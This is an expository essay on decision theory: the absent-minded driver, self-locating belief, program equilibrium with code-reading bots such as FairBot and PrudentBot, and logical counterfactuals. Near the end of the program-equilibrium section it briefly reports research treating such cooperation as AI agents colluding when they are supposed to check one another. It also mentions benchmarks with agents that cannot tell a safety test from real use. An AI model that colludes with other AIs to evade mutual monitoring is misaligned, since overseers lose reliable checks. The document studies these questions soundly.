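The philosopher Silvia Milano and the game theorist Andrés Perea raise a deeper objection, that the "players" at the two exits are stages of one person with the same evidence and the same way of reasoning. If one would choose differently, so would the other, and FDT treats copies the same way. When b and c must be equal, the payoff in Gilboa's game becomes 4b − 3b², the formula for the plan.

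### Counting trips or counting exits

Setting b equal to c in Aumann, Hart and Perry's formula gives a different result:

(8p − 6p²) / (1 + p)

This expected payoff is highest, at about 1.67, when p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. But if the driver continues with that probability at both exits, she averages 1.28 per trip, less than the 1.33 she would get by keeping to her plan.

The numerator is twice the value of a trip and the denominator is the average number of exits she comes to, so the formula gives an average per exit, not per trip. In 900 trips with the 2/3 coin, she takes the first exit and gets nothing on 300, gets home on 200, and ends up at the motel on 400. The total is 1,200, or 4/3 per trip. Suppose someone records the trip's eventual payoff at every exit she comes to. The 600 trips that pass the first exit appear twice in this record and the 300 that end there appear once, so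 the average entry is 2,400/1,500 = 1.6. The trips that end at the first exit get too little weight, so a driver who maximizes this average is too willing to leave. The record would be a good guide to bets offered separately at each exit, but she gets home or to the motel only once per trip.

How to weight the exits is a question about self-locating belief, or belief about where or when one is. In the standard example, the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters wake a subject once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. "Thirders" think that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/3, because on average only a third of awakenings follow heads. "Halfers" think she should stay at 1/2, because she always knew she would wake up.

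Schwarz argues that the driver's paradox depends on thirding. A halfer with the 2/3 coin counts each trip once, however many exits it includes, so she gives being at the first exit a probability of 2/3 instead of the thirder's 3/5. When b equals c, her expected payoff at an exit is then 4p − 3p², so she agrees with her plan. But if she learns that she is at the first exit, she must give continuing a probability of only 1/2, even though the coin favours continuing two to one and she hasn't tossed it yet. A later version, double halving, avoids this by returning to the coin's known chance once she knows where she is.

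In *Lost memories and useless coins* (2015), Schwarz shows that the solution depends on two choices, between halfing and thirding and between EDT and CDT, and that all four combinations differ. His earlier draft gives these results for the driver:

| | CDT: other exit held fixed | EDT: same choice at both exits |
|---|---|---|
| Thirding | 2/3, expecting 1.6 | 0.53, expecting 1.67 |
| Halfing | No stable probability | 2/3, expecting 1.33 |

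The economists mentioned neither decision theory. Schwarz points out that Piccione and Rubinstein implicitly used EDT when they let one choice of p apply at both exits, but overlooked that the probability of being at the first exit also depends on p. The corrected formula, which peaks at 0.53, appears in an appendix to a 2003 paper by Rabinowicz. Rabinowicz didn't think the driver's change of mind was paradoxical, because at an exit the driver realizes she may already be at the second and so may no longer be able to carry out her whole strategy. Her problem is therefore different from the one she had at the start.

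### A defence of 0.53

Milano and Perea also think that the driver's problem changes. They divide the trip into two periods. When she sees an exit, she can rule out being in the second period having already taken the first exit. They argue that she has therefore learned something, and that ordinary updating leads her to 0.53. The best plan before the trip is 2/3, and they hold that a rational driver can foresee departing from it.

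Their main argument uses bets. Suppose a driver with the 2/3 coin keeps her probability of avoiding the dangerous area at 2/3 when she sees an exit. We can construct bets that exploit her:

- Before the trip, she wins $3 if she avoids the area and loses $5.50 if she doesn't.
- At each exit, she loses $2 if she avoids the area and wins $5 if she doesn't.

Each bet looks favourable at a probability of 2/3. If she takes them all and avoids the area, she passes two exits and loses $4 on the second kind of bet, for a net loss of $1. Otherwise, she loses 50 cents. Milano and Perea prove that only a driver who updates as they recommend is safe from every pair of bets of this form.

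However, this driver loses because she evaluates each bet at an exit as though she would accept it only once. A policy of accepting it is worth 2/3 × (−$4) + 1/3 × $5 = −$1, so she would refuse if she evaluated the policy instead. Milano and Perea assume that she can't control her betting at the other exit, but they calculate 0.53 by assuming that her choice of p applies at both. If she also treats her decision to bet as applying at both exits, she can keep to 2/3 without losing money to this bookmaker.

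They also offer a version in which the driver doesn't know at which exits she will be absent-minded. She drives past those exits without noticing them. Before the trip, she should plan to leave if 4 times the probability of missing only the first exit, plus the probability of missing both, exceeds 1. When she notices an exit, she learns that she won't miss both, but her preference stays the same because both plans would have had the same result in that case. This removes the conflict by changing the story, since the original driver notices every exit she reaches and only forgets it later.

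### Dai's question to the economists

Dai took up the driver on LessWrong in 2009. He observed that UDT amounts to planning-optimality in problems like this one. A UDT1 agent that receives a random string at each exit compares its possible outputs by the average payoff of the whole trip, and returns "exit" for one-third of the strings. It never needs the probability of being at the first exit. Dai asked why Aumann, Hart and Perry had developed action-optimality when the driver could simply remember or recompute the best plan at each exit and carry it out. He thought it would be too easy to call them crazy, and offered several guesses:

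- The simple solution was too obvious to publish.
- It ignored the probability of being at the first exit, which seems as if it should matter.
- It seemed too alien for human beings.
- They weren't thinking about an AI that could adopt whatever decision theory it liked.
- Aumann's background in game theory made an equilibrium look natural.
- They were trying to solve one puzzle, without having all the related ones in front of them.

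The guesses about probability and game theory fit the exchange well. Aumann, Hart and Perry corrected Piccione and Rubinstein's treatment of the probability instead of dropping it, and both their solution and Gilboa's are equilibria. The guess about obviousness is less convincing because, according to Schwarz, every paper on the driver in that 1997 issue supported keeping to the 2/3 coin. The economists wanted to know whether a driver at an exit could also see doing so as her best choice.

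Dai wrote that Aumann, Hart and Perry never argued against recomputing the plan, which is true only in a narrow sense. They objected to Piccione and Rubinstein that the driver controls one exit at a time, and anyone who accepts this premise needs another reason to act on a formula that varies both choices together. UDT rejects the premise. Piccione and Rubinstein also went beyond this single puzzle and proved a general theorem about forgetful agents. The theorem didn't cover predictors, and none of the solutions was meant to address Newcomb's problem or Parfit's hitchhiker.

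Some readers of Dai's post felt that UDT left something out. One commented that the theory worked but wasn't very satisfying as an account of belief, because a driver at an exit presumably has some opinion about where she is.

### When acting agrees with planning

Piccione and Rubinstein proved that the best plan is always an equilibrium for an agent who combines CDT with thirding, even in problems much more complicated than the driver's. The driver's problem shows why. At an exit, a CDT agent who accepts thirding and expects to continue with probability p has an expected gain of (4 − 6p)/(1 + p) from continuing instead of leaving. Multiplying this by 1 + p, the average number of exits she reaches, gives 4 − 6p, which is the slope of V(p). That slope is zero at the best plan, so she can't gain by changing a single act.

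Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) state in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that every ex ante optimal strategy is an equilibrium for EDT with double halving, and that every such equilibrium is also one for CDT with thirding. Neither converse holds. In one of their games, an agent can come to the same fork twice without knowing it, and then must choose X or Y. She earns 5 if she goes left the first time, right the second time and then chooses X. She earns 1 if she goes right the first time and then chooses Y. Anything else, including going straight on at the fork, earns nothing.

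| Strategy | Ex ante value | Equilibrium for CDT with thirding? | Equilibrium for EDT with double halving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on, then X | 0 | Yes | No |
| Right, then Y | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Left or right with equal chance, then X | 1.25 | Yes | Yes |

The CDT agent can get stuck in the first row because no single change earns anything. The EDT agent escapes because she expects to make the same change on both visits to the fork. But she can get stuck in the second row, because to improve on it she has to both change what she does at the fork and switch from Y to X. UDT1 had the same problem in Dai's two-room game.

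Other writers have tried to extend the result to predictors. In Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, the agent in Newcomb's problem thinks she may be a simulation inside the predictor. If she gives this a probability of ½, taking only box B is worth ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500 more to her than taking both. She can therefore follow CDT and still take one box. She thinks she is choosing either the act or the prediction and doesn't know which, whereas an FDT agent thinks she is choosing both.

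Cooper and colleagues ask how widely this approach applies. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who chooses twice, with no memory of the first choice when she makes the second, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates each time with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Dorothea can imagine that Theodora runs three simulations of her before each choice, then follows the majority with probability 5/6 and does the opposite otherwise. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so if Dorothea is a thirder, she gives herself a 1/7 chance of being real.

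With these beliefs, a CDT agent has three equilibria: never cooperating, cooperating about 36% of the time and cooperating about 88% of the time. The last is the best policy, worth about 2.19, while cooperating 36% of the time is the worst, worth about 1.68. A CDT agent with the right beliefs can therefore consistently endorse either the best policy or the worst, and she has to compare them ex ante to find out which is better.

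The method works whenever the other party's behaviour is a differentiable function of the agent's policy. The agent doesn't need to believe in literal simulations, because Cooper and colleagues define suitable beliefs directly from the function's slope. They prove that the method sometimes fails if the function can jump. In one decision problem, the only ex ante optimal policy is not an equilibrium for CDT under any theory of self-locating belief that meets two modest conditions. The theory must give some probability to being any exact copy of the agent that might exist, and none to being in a situation that has no chance of arising.

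A version of Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem also appeared in the AI safety literature. Jessica Taylor wrote on the Alignment Forum in 2016 that, in a certain class of environments without memory, "every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy". SIA, the self-indication assumption, is another name for thirding.

### How hard is it to find the best plan?

Recomputing the plan at each exit is easy for the driver because she only has to find the top of a parabola. In general, the value of a strategy is a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's acts, and its degree rises with the number of times she may have to act. For example, suppose there are three identical exits, and leaving at the third is worth 10, leaving earlier is worth 0, and passing all three is worth 1. If the driver passes each exit with probability p, the value is 10p²(1 − p) + p³, which has a maximum of about 1.83 at p = 20/27.

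Tewolde and colleagues show that any polynomial over probabilities of this kind can arise from some decision problem with imperfect recall. Finding the best plan is therefore as hard as maximizing polynomials in general. The problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method solves every case unless a very widely held conjecture in computer science is false. It is NP-hard even for trees with a single information set and at most three moves in a row. An agent with perfect recall, by contrast, can find her best plan efficiently.

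Finding an equilibrium for CDT with thirding seems to be easier, though no efficient method is known for every case. An agent can look for one by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting her strategy in the direction that improves it fastest until no small change helps. This gives action-optimality a practical use that Dai didn't consider, because an agent who can't compute the best plan may still be able to find a strategy in which she has no reason to change any single act.

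In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first benchmarks for such problems. Some involve AI systems that must delete private information, and others agents that can't tell whether they are in a safety test or in real use. They compared algorithms on 61 problems. Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best plan if it finishes, failed on all but tiny problems. Gradient methods, which look only for equilibria, could handle much larger ones.

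The most successful algorithms used regret matching, a technique from research on poker and other two-player games. For each act, the algorithm keeps a running total of how much better that act would have done than the current strategy, and chooses acts in proportion to their positive totals. Tewolde and colleagues found that regret matching was consistently faster than gradient methods, often by orders of magnitude. Its strategies also did at least as well as those the gradient methods found, and often better, although they are not guaranteed to be the best plans.

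## What changes when the agent is treated as an algorithm?

The absent-minded driver has to follow the same instruction at both exits because she can't tell them apart. A computer program likewise has to give the same output wherever it runs on the same input, so Dai's agent in *Towards a New Decision Theory* chooses its output for all those places at once.

Other programs can also read the agent's code and work out what it would do, and the code can refer to itself. Gauthier had to assume that people are translucent, so that constrained maximizers recognize one another with some probability. If the players are deterministic programs that can read each other's code, this probability isn't needed, because a program and its input determine its output. The output may still be hard to work out, especially if each program is trying to predict the other.

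### Programs that recognize their copies

In 1987 Binmore suggested modelling rational players as Turing machines (idealized computers) that exchange Gödel numbers before they play. A machine's Gödel number encodes its whole program. His reason, quoted in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), was that a rational player should be able to exploit opponents who play badly, not just assume that they reason as she does. Barasz and colleagues note that he still considered cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma irrational.

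Howard used Binmore's idea in an imaginary tournament, in which each program reads its opponent's code and then plays a single prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A program could try to simulate its opponent, but if the opponent does the same, neither ever finishes. Howard's program, MIRROR, avoids this by comparing the text of its opponent's code with its own. It cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. If five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect all play one another, each MIRROR scores 13 and each defector scores 9.

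Howard shows how a program can recognize its own text without containing a complete copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on. He writes the instructions twice, the second time in quotation marks. The program checks that the opponent's text starts with the quoted passage and then repeats it in quotation marks. He gives a working version in BASIC. As his article was about to be printed, he learned that Preston McAfee had independently proved the same result in an unpublished 1984 paper.

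MIRROR is fragile. Howard points out that adding a few spaces to one line creates a second type of program, and that the two types defect against each other even though they don't differ in any important way. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) makes the same point about changing a comment in the code.

Howard also describes a more flexible version that compares only the subroutines the two programs use to play the dilemma, so the programs can differ in every other way. This is close to FDT, which also doesn't require agents to be alike in general. But Howard's program still compares texts, while in FDT what matters is whether two agents compute the same function. The economist Mikio Nakayama generalized MIRROR to a "kinship-recognizing program", which cooperates with similar programs as well as exact copies. However, a computer has to carry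 out the test for kinship, and no test it can carry out will pick out exactly those programs that behave alike.

### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) developed a general theory of such games. It starts from another of von Neumann's ideas, that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read. In a program equilibrium, no player would gain by submitting a different program while the others kept theirs. Two copies of a program like MIRROR are an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, because if one player submitted anything else, the other player's copy would defect, and the player who switched would get at most 1 instead of 2.

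Tennenholtz then proves that the possible payoffs in a program equilibrium are exactly those that the players could get by choosing their strategies independently and that give each player at least her threat point. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff that the others can hold her to if she responds as well as she can. Game theorists call such results folk theorems, and had already proved similar ones for repeated games.

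The proof generalizes the copy-matching program:

1. Choose the combination of strategies that the players are to follow.
2. Write a program that contains each player's part in it, along with the strategies that would hold each player to her threat point.
3. Have every player submit this program, which compares all the submitted texts.
4. If the texts match, it plays its own player's part. If one player's text differs, it plays its part in holding that player to her threat point.

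Nobody gains by submitting something else, because the others would then hold her to a payoff no higher than the one she already gets.

The theorem covers unfair outcomes as well as cooperative ones. With Howard's payoffs, each player's threat point is 1. If the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates with probability 0.6, they get 1.2 and 2.4 on average. Both payoffs exceed 1, so some pair of programs sustains this outcome too. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium. Tennenholtz's theorem therefore shows that programs can sustain cooperation, but it gives no reason to expect it.

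### How two programs can prove that they will cooperate

Barasz and colleagues, who included Yudkowsky, wanted programs to cooperate even if their texts differed. They developed their approach at a 2013 workshop held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. Their simplest program, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. The proof must be in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot.

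Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots always cooperate with each other, a result that Vladimir Slepnev first proved in an unpublished draft. This is not obvious, because each FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other will, and joint cooperation and joint defection both seem consistent with that rule. Both outcomes also seem consistent for Gauthier's constrained maximizers, each of whom cooperates only if she expects the other to.

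Their proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose that a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true". According to Löb's theorem, it can then prove P itself. This doesn't make every statement provable. We normally take it for granted that proven statements are true, but it follows from Löb's theorem that the system can establish this about its own proofs only for statements it can already prove.

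Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The argument has five steps:

1. The second FairBot's code implies that if A has a proof, B is true. The first FairBot's code implies that if B has a proof, A is true.
2. If both statements have proofs, then both are true.
3. A proof of "A and B" would supply a proof of each.
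4. So if "A and B" has a proof, it is true. Peano arithmetic can itself carry out the reasoning up to this point.
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic therefore proves "A and B". Each FairBot's condition is met, and both cooperate.

The argument doesn't require the programs to have the same text, so FairBots written in different languages still cooperate. In many cases they cooperate even if they use different axioms.

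The two programs cooperate rather than defect because each looks for a proof that the other will *cooperate*. If each instead cooperated unless it could prove that the other would *defect*, both would defect, even though this rule sounds more generous. The same argument shows this once cooperation and defection are swapped throughout.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could get a payoff of 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues think it should defect, because an unconditional cooperator may not be something we owe cooperation to. They imagine someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect her friends. The virus could mutate to make her sicker but almost certainly won't, so she is formally in a prisoner's dilemma with an unconditional cooperator. Cooperating would mean spreading the virus, which nobody thinks she should do.

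Their second program, PrudentBot, therefore cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. To prove the second condition about FairBot, PrudentBot has to rule out that FairBot finds a false proof that the defector will cooperate. This requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot uses a stronger system for the second condition. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against unconditional cooperators.

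The philosopher Peter Danielson had recommended a similar rule in *Artificial Morality* (1992), which develops Gauthier's project with computer programs as players. His "reciprocal cooperator" cooperates only if its partner would cooperate in response to cooperation and defect in response to defection, so it too exploits unconditional cooperators. Tennenholtz credits Howard and Danielson with discussing such conditional moves, but Barasz and colleagues don't cite Danielson's book. Barasz and colleagues added a way for differently written programs to settle on cooperation when each one's act depends on the other's.

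They also show that no program does best against every opponent, since someone could always write an opponent that cooperates with everything except that program. When they ask whether their results mean that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in real one-shot dilemmas, they answer "no, not yet". Real agents rarely exchange source code reliably, and searching for the proofs could take too long to be practical.

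### Running the other program instead

Proof is a poor method when the opponent is a large neural network, because it may be hard or impossible to prove anything about what the network will do. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, returned to simulation and found a way to stop the regress. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates what its opponent would do against it and does the same.

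When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends with probability 1. If ε is 5%, the chain contains 20 program runs on average. The last program cooperates without simulating anything, and each earlier one copies the move of the program it simulated, so both players cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

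An opponent can exploit the program slightly. With Howard's payoffs, an opponent that cooperates with probability p gets

1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p

on average. This rises with p if ε is below one half, so it pays to cooperate. When ε is 5%, an unconditional defector gets 1.10 and an unconditional cooperator gets 2. The table shows what each program does against four opponents.

| Program | Always cooperates | Always defects | Exact copy | Copy with different text |
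|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRROR | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| FairBot | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| PrudentBot | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Oesterheld's program, ε = 5% | Cooperate | Defect 95% of the time | Cooperate | Cooperate |

With three players, the simulations can multiply forever, because a program that simulates both opponents with probability 1 − ε starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, which is nearly two when ε is small. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to determine how many levels of simulation to run, and passes a shortened version to the programs it simulates, so they run fewer levels.

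With this shared sequence, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem almost as broad as Tennenholtz's, but each player must get strictly more than her threat point. The theorem also covers outcomes in which the players' acts are correlated. They show that without shared randomness, programs that simulate each other, and so don't depend on exact wording, can't sustain all the equilibria that Tennenholtz found using text comparison.

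### When programs know less about each other

A real program also has to stop looking for proofs at some point. Two FairBots with a limit on proof length still cooperate with each other if the limit is high enough. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* shows this by proving a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Without that theorem, it might seem that the two would defect, because each would have to prove that the other proves that it proves something, and so on without end.

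In 2022, Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell left open what happens when two such programs, DupocBot and CupodBot, meet. DupocBot, which is FairBot with a limit, defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation, while CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled the question.

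Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program's code produces the other program. Duclaux and colleagues use a proof system that treats the two words symmetrically, so exchanging them in any valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite choices when they play each other. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect, and CupodBot cooperates and gets nothing. The result holds for any limit on proof length, but only for proof systems with this symmetry. Duclaux and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program for verifying mathematics.

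They then reintroduce something like Gauthier's translucency by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing, instead of its opponent's code. One version of DupocBot adds up the probabilities of the programs it can prove would cooperate with it, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold. This program can be exploited because its actual opponent may not be one of those it counted.

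Duclaux and colleagues prove that reading only part of an opponent's program may not help at all. Suppose each player can always replace her program with one that looks the same to the other player but acts however she likes. Then equilibria in which nobody randomizes over programs have the same outcomes as in the original game, so both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma. This matches Gauthier's result for people whose dispositions nobody can read.

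In Duclaux and colleagues' computer experiments, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and also led to more cooperation in a model where successful programs become more common over time. They don't treat this as good news, because they use the dilemma to represent AI agents colluding when they are supposed to check one another. Other recent papers have brought language models into these games. One of them, *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), uses Hofstadter's payoffs.

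### A theorem about programs and a norm for agents

A causal decision theorist can accept all these results. If her opponent has submitted MIRROR, submitting MIRROR herself *causes* the opponent's program to cooperate, because it reads her code before it acts. Choosing a program is a way of binding oneself in advance, which CDT has always allowed. The programs themselves don't need a decision theory. FairBot looks for a proof and acts on the result, without comparing payoffs.

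UDT and FDT add the norm that an agent should choose as though it were determining its algorithm's output everywhere the algorithm runs. One of Howard's examples shows the difference. A fast program has time to predict what a slow program will do, and then does the same. Because the prediction is always right, the slow program gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. Howard observes that the slow program faces Newcomb's problem.

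Someone who writes the slow program, knowing how the fast one works, has an ordinary causal reason to make it cooperate. But if the slow program itself used CDT to decide while running, it would defect, for the same reason that a CDT agent takes both boxes, and the fast program would defect too. A slow program that used FDT would cooperate. A causal decision theorist can accept that cooperating programs do better here, as Howard's tournament shows, and still deny that the running program has any reason to cooperate.

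In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue for the norm with the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which CDT agents defect. They agree that a programmer who could rewrite only one copy before it acted should make it defect. But they say that a programmer writing the code for both should not have them follow CDT, and that an agent already in this position should also cooperate. Their reason is that one twin cannot cooperate while the other defects, so CDT compares outcomes that can't occur.

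A causal decision theorist would agree about both programmers, because each chooses her code for its effects. The theorist would reject only the claim about the running agent, which no theorem about program equilibrium supports. Soares and Fallenstein add that it seems prudent to cooperate even if the opponent is only 90% likely to make the same choice. With Howard's payoffs, cooperating then has an expected payoff of 1.8 and defecting 1.2. But an EDT agent would do the same calculation, so the example doesn't show that the reason to cooperate is a shared algorithm rather than just evidence about what the opponent will do.

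The theorems and the norm also apply to different cases. FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate although they compute different functions, so neither is choosing for the other. Two copies of an FDT agent can cooperate in separate rooms, without reading each other's code. Two programs that always defect are in equilibrium even if they are exact copies, but an agent that chose for both copies would have them cooperate.

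A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes a case that is harder to classify, in which two people each design an AI, knowing that the AIs will play one prisoner's dilemma without seeing each other's source code. Each designer's payoff includes her AI's score. The commenter thinks that people may rationally defect in a one-shot dilemma, and that designers who would defect should build AIs that do the same, even if this means adding an exception to their decision theory. Programs that rely on reading the other player's code would not work here. Under UDT, the AIs should cooperate if their outputs are closely enough connected, but two people working separately might write very different programs.

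To apply the norm, each AI would have to work out how a different output from its own algorithm would affect what the other does. This isn't straightforward even if it can read both programs' code, because an agent that looks for proofs about its own actions can find misleading ones.

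## What do logical counterfactuals add, and is there a working account of them?

An FDT agent facing Newcomb's problem has to work out what would be in box B for each output her decision function might return. Since the function has only one output, one of her suppositions is impossible, just as it is impossible for 2 + 2 to equal 5. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would hold if a fixed computation had an output that it doesn't have. Philosophers call any conditional that supposes something impossible a counterpossible.

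FDT needs logical counterfactuals so that the prediction in Newcomb's problem varies with the agent's output, while whether there are termites in XOR blackmail does not. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) attributes the prediction's dependence on the output to "logical rather than causal reasons".

Yudkowsky and Soares first wrote their rule with a *true* operator, which would take any logical sentence and give the probabilities that would hold if it were true. It could be used to ask how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though neither claim's truth value could have been different. They couldn't see how to define the operator, so the final version of the rule takes a finished graph of dependences as an input. Pearl explained how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that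 doing the same for subjunctive dependence is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

Soares and Fallenstein explain some of the difficulty. A description of the world in terms of molecules doesn't label the parts that run the agent's algorithm. An opponent might run the same algorithm in another programming language, or a predictor might use only a rough model of it. If the opponent copies the agent's move 80% of the time and otherwise does the opposite, a person can easily draw the right graph, but nobody has a general method for deriving it.

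### How an agent can prove its way to $5

Some researchers hoped to do without the graph by having the agent prove what would follow from each of its acts. The five-and-ten problem shows how this can go wrong. An agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code and the code of its world, which pays out whatever amount the agent takes. It searches for a proof of the form "if I take $5 I get x, and if I take $10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10.

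Let P be the sentence "if I take $5 I get $5, and if I take $10 I get $0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes $5, because 5 is more than 0.
2. The agent then gets $5, so what P says about taking $5 is true. In formal logic, an "if" sentence also counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. Since the agent doesn't take $10, what P says about taking $10 is true as well.
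3. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's axioms can prove this from its code.
4. By Löb's theorem, which also makes two FairBots cooperate, P therefore has a proof.
5. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes $5.

The agent never proves anything false, although *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* doubts that the argument is valid. "If I take $10 I get $0" is true only because the agent takes $5, which also makes "if I take $10 I get $10" true. Researchers call a proof like this spurious. Extra computing time leads to a worse result here, since an agent that stopped searching early would have taken the $10.

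A person might also predict something absurd about an act she won't perform, for example that she would have to be blind to take the $5. This does no harm, because she takes the $10 anyway. The agent, by contrast, makes its absurd prediction about the better option, and it never finds out that the prediction was wrong because it never takes that option.

A CDT agent with an ordinary causal graph avoids this problem, as does an FDT agent with the right graph. Each sets its choice to $10, follows the arrows and calculates that it would get $10. But an ordinary causal graph would not cover the cases with twins and predictors that the proof-based approach was meant to handle.

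### Better proofs

The agent could instead search for any proofs about what its acts lead to, starting with the shortest, and take the act with the higher proven payoff. In a world this simple, the sensible proofs are very short, so the agent takes the $10. But if we replace the world with a more complicated program that pays out the same amounts, the sensible proofs get longer while the spurious ones stay about the same length, so the agent may find a spurious proof first.

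Another repair is the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it won't perform some act immediately performs that act. If the agent's axioms prove only truths, it can never find such a proof, so it can't dismiss the $10 on the grounds that it has proved it won't take it.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that goes through possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks whether Peano arithmetic proves that some policy leads there, and it returns the first such policy it finds. In the five-and-ten problem, it starts with $10 and finds the proof that taking $10 leads to that outcome. Arithmetic could prove that taking $5 leads to $10 only by proving that the agent doesn't take $5, but the agent would then take $5, contradicting the proof. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen showed in 2014 that such an agent reliably finds the best policy among those whose outcomes arithmetic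 can prove.

However, the agent needs a halting oracle to know that a proof does *not* exist. This is an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever stop. Soares and Fallenstein accept this requirement because they want to define the best choice, not to write a practical program. They are more concerned that the method works only when the algorithm evaluates itself. Suppose it evaluates a program that always returns "low", in a world where "high" is worth 3, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. Arithmetic proves that this program never returns "medium", so it also proves that if the program did return "medium", the result would be worth 3. The algorithm may therefore name "medium" as the best policy. The method also needs a proof of what a policy leads to, which may not exist in an uncertain world.

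### Probabilities and random acts

An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs has a similar problem. The probability of B given A is P(A and B)/P(A), which is 0/0 if A is an act that the agent is certain not to perform. A little uncertainty makes the formula usable, but the answers can still be bad. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent chooses between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would have done, and she then needs a $1,000 check-up. If she nearly always takes the $1, taking the $100 is a sign that a cosmic ray has hit her, so she expects to lose $900 by taking it. If she follows EDT, she therefore takes the $1, and taking the $100 remains a sign of a cosmic ray.

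Logical induction, a method from 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It works like a betting market in which simple programs trade contracts on the statements, and the prices serve as probabilities. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows that the five-and-ten problem can return in this setting. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and bets that the agent would get nothing if it took $10. The agent trusts the market and takes $5. The market then cancels the bet because the agent didn't take $10, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet next time.

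Commenters on the post pointed out that, in this version, the agent takes the $10 if the market gives probability 1 to anything already proved and its prices respect simple logical relations. But researchers wanted logical induction for problems in which the agent can't prove what its acts would lead to, and this remedy doesn't help there.

Alternatively, the agent could occasionally act at random, in ways it can't foresee. Sometimes it will then take the $10, and the misleading trader will lose money. Over many rounds, the agent learns to take the $10 in all but a small fraction of cases. However, a random act could be disastrous. The agent also learns only what happens when it acts *unpredictably*. If an interviewer can read a job applicant's source code, a single random theft might pay off for her, but she wouldn't get the job if she were disposed to steal.

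The post describes a form of Newcomb's problem in which this drawback costs the agent most of what it could have earned. For example, suppose the agent earns whatever it takes, plus $100 multiplied by the probability that a predictor gives to its taking $5. The predictor can't foresee the random acts any better than the agent can, so on those occasions the bonus is the same whichever amount the agent takes, and taking $10 always earns $5 more. The agent therefore learns to take $10, the predictor learns to expect this, and the agent earns about $10 a round. If it had reliably taken $5, it would have earned about $105.

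### Knowing too much mathematics

Extra computing power can harm an agent even without spurious proofs. *Example decision theory problem*, by the LessWrong contributor cousin_it, poses a version of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor", in which the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can only reason about the agent's code in general terms, but the agent can run the predictor's program and learn its prediction. The agent then knows the contents of box B as a mathematical fact, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whether B is full or empty. Without running the agent, the predictor can foresee that it will take both boxes, so it leaves B empty. An agent too weak to run the predictor might have taken only box B and received $1,000,000.

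Soares and Fallenstein describe a game by Vladimir Slepnev with the same moral. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets her own number in dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. A human plays against a UDT agent that can simulate her completely. She knows little about UDT except that it predicts well, so she writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1.

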